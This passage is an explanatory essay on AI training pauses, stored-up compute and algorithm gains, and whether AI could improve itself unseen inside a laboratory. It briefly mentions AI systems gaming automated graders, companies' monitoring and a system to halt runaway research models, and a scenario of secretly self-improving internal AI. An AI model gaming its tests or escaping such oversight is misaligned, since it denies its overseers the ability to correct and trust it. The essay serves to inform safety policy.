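| Algorithms | Build up if research continues | Add to the jump, if developers have enough chips to use them |
| Abilities of existing models | Come into use gradually, including the dangerous ones | Start to build up again as new models arrive |

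Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and that algorithms become about three times as efficient. They also discuss evidence that many new algorithms pay off only at large scale. In an extreme version of this idea, capability is

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Set both to 1 at the start of a one-year pause. If research continues, A rises to 3, but capability stays at 1 because nobody may train a larger model. When the pause ends, T can rise to 3.3 and capability jumps to 9.9. If the pause had stopped research on algorithms as well, capability would have risen only to 3.3.

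Capability would have reached 9.9 on the same date without the pause. Because the pause removes the intermediate models, people get less practice with moderately dangerous systems before they face very dangerous ones, but they also avoid a year of exposure to those moderately dangerous systems. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much people learn from the intermediate models and how much they could learn in other ways.

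The stored jump might also be smaller than in this example. As Cunningham and colleagues note, researchers have less reason to look for algorithms that work at large scale if they can't use them. They would also struggle to test such algorithms without large experiments, and companies might order fewer chips. Governments could also make developers resume in stages. If each new run could use at most twice the effective compute of the last, developers would need four runs to cover a tenfold gap, and could study each model before starting the next.

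OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones about the models' behaviour and its safeguards. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that by November OpenAI had a system that could stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

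A short pause adds little to the effective compute available for a training run. The same site reports that OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days, which would add about 7% at the growth rates above. Anthropic's six-week delay in training new models, which InfoCom mentions, would add about 30%. A year-long pause would add much more. A pause by only one company is also different, because its rivals' models keep improving while it studies its own.

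A pause on training does less for safety if there is already a large overhang of unused capability, because it doesn't stop criminals from finding new uses for existing models. But it would give researchers time to understand those models, which they rarely have when a new one arrives every few months.

### Can AI improve itself behind closed doors?

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional company automates its own research and keeps its strongest models for internal use. Within about a year of automating coding, it has AI far better than people at every cognitive task, while the public still uses weaker versions. If this is possible, adoption figures would give almost no warning of it.

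Anthropic's figures suggest that the process has at least partly begun. The company reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

If AI does a large share of the work, the gain in speed isn't necessarily as large. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true gain could be larger because Claude also helps with much of the rest, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking its work. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR later estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, but its range was wide enough to be compatible with Anthropic's finding.

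A faster pace can also level off. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In their estimate, the condition is

r × u × 6.5 > 1

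In this condition, u is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 is the number of points the index rises when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The remaining factor, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is taken to be 1, and each index point would have to add at least 15% to research effort.

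Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per index point. They base this on reports from engineers at Anthropic that Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which its models gained 16 index points (4^(1/16) is about 1.09). They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would imply only about 4% per point.

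The conclusion is sensitive to r, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, instead of three times. If research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9% estimate. But research effort has probably grown faster too, since OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. The feedback is probably too weak to sustain itself now, but the margin is uncertain and Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

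Watching the pace of progress may not reveal when AI self-improvement becomes strong enough to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model similar to those for epidemics, in which small improvements either fade or compound from one generation to the next. Compounding can begin before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be fast without compounding, for example because companies are buying more chips.

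Even strong feedback might improve only some abilities. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that a closed laboratory can't produce superhuman general AI because models need practice on real problems. The internet contains plenty of code, but no comparable record of how people negotiate or run a company. Reed thinks simulations can't supply that record because nobody knows how customers or opponents will respond until they do. He expects an isolated AI to get better at its tests without getting much better at the work. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark.

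Narayanan similarly argued that slow adoption holds back the models. Slow adoption also reduces the sales that help pay for computing power, although investors can cover the gap for a while. Reed's argument is less convincing if models become much better at learning from little experience. He doubts that developers could design a method for this without a varied set of real problems to test it on, but customers already give them many such problems.

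An AI doesn't have to be good at everything to be dangerous, so Reed goes too far in concluding that AI policy may be paying too much attention to internal use. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. A computer can also check the results of much of hacking. A laboratory could therefore develop a model that is extremely good at hacking without learning anything new about running a company, and the July incident shows that such a model can cause trouble before its release.

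Outsiders can't measure most of this. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of a sudden gain in capability, and think developers are best placed to track it. They expect individual companies to be reluctant to publish the figures, for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulation, so they suggest that the industry or governments agree on common measures. The most useful measures for the calculation above would be each company's spending on researchers, experiments and AI agents, and how much each new model speeds up its research.
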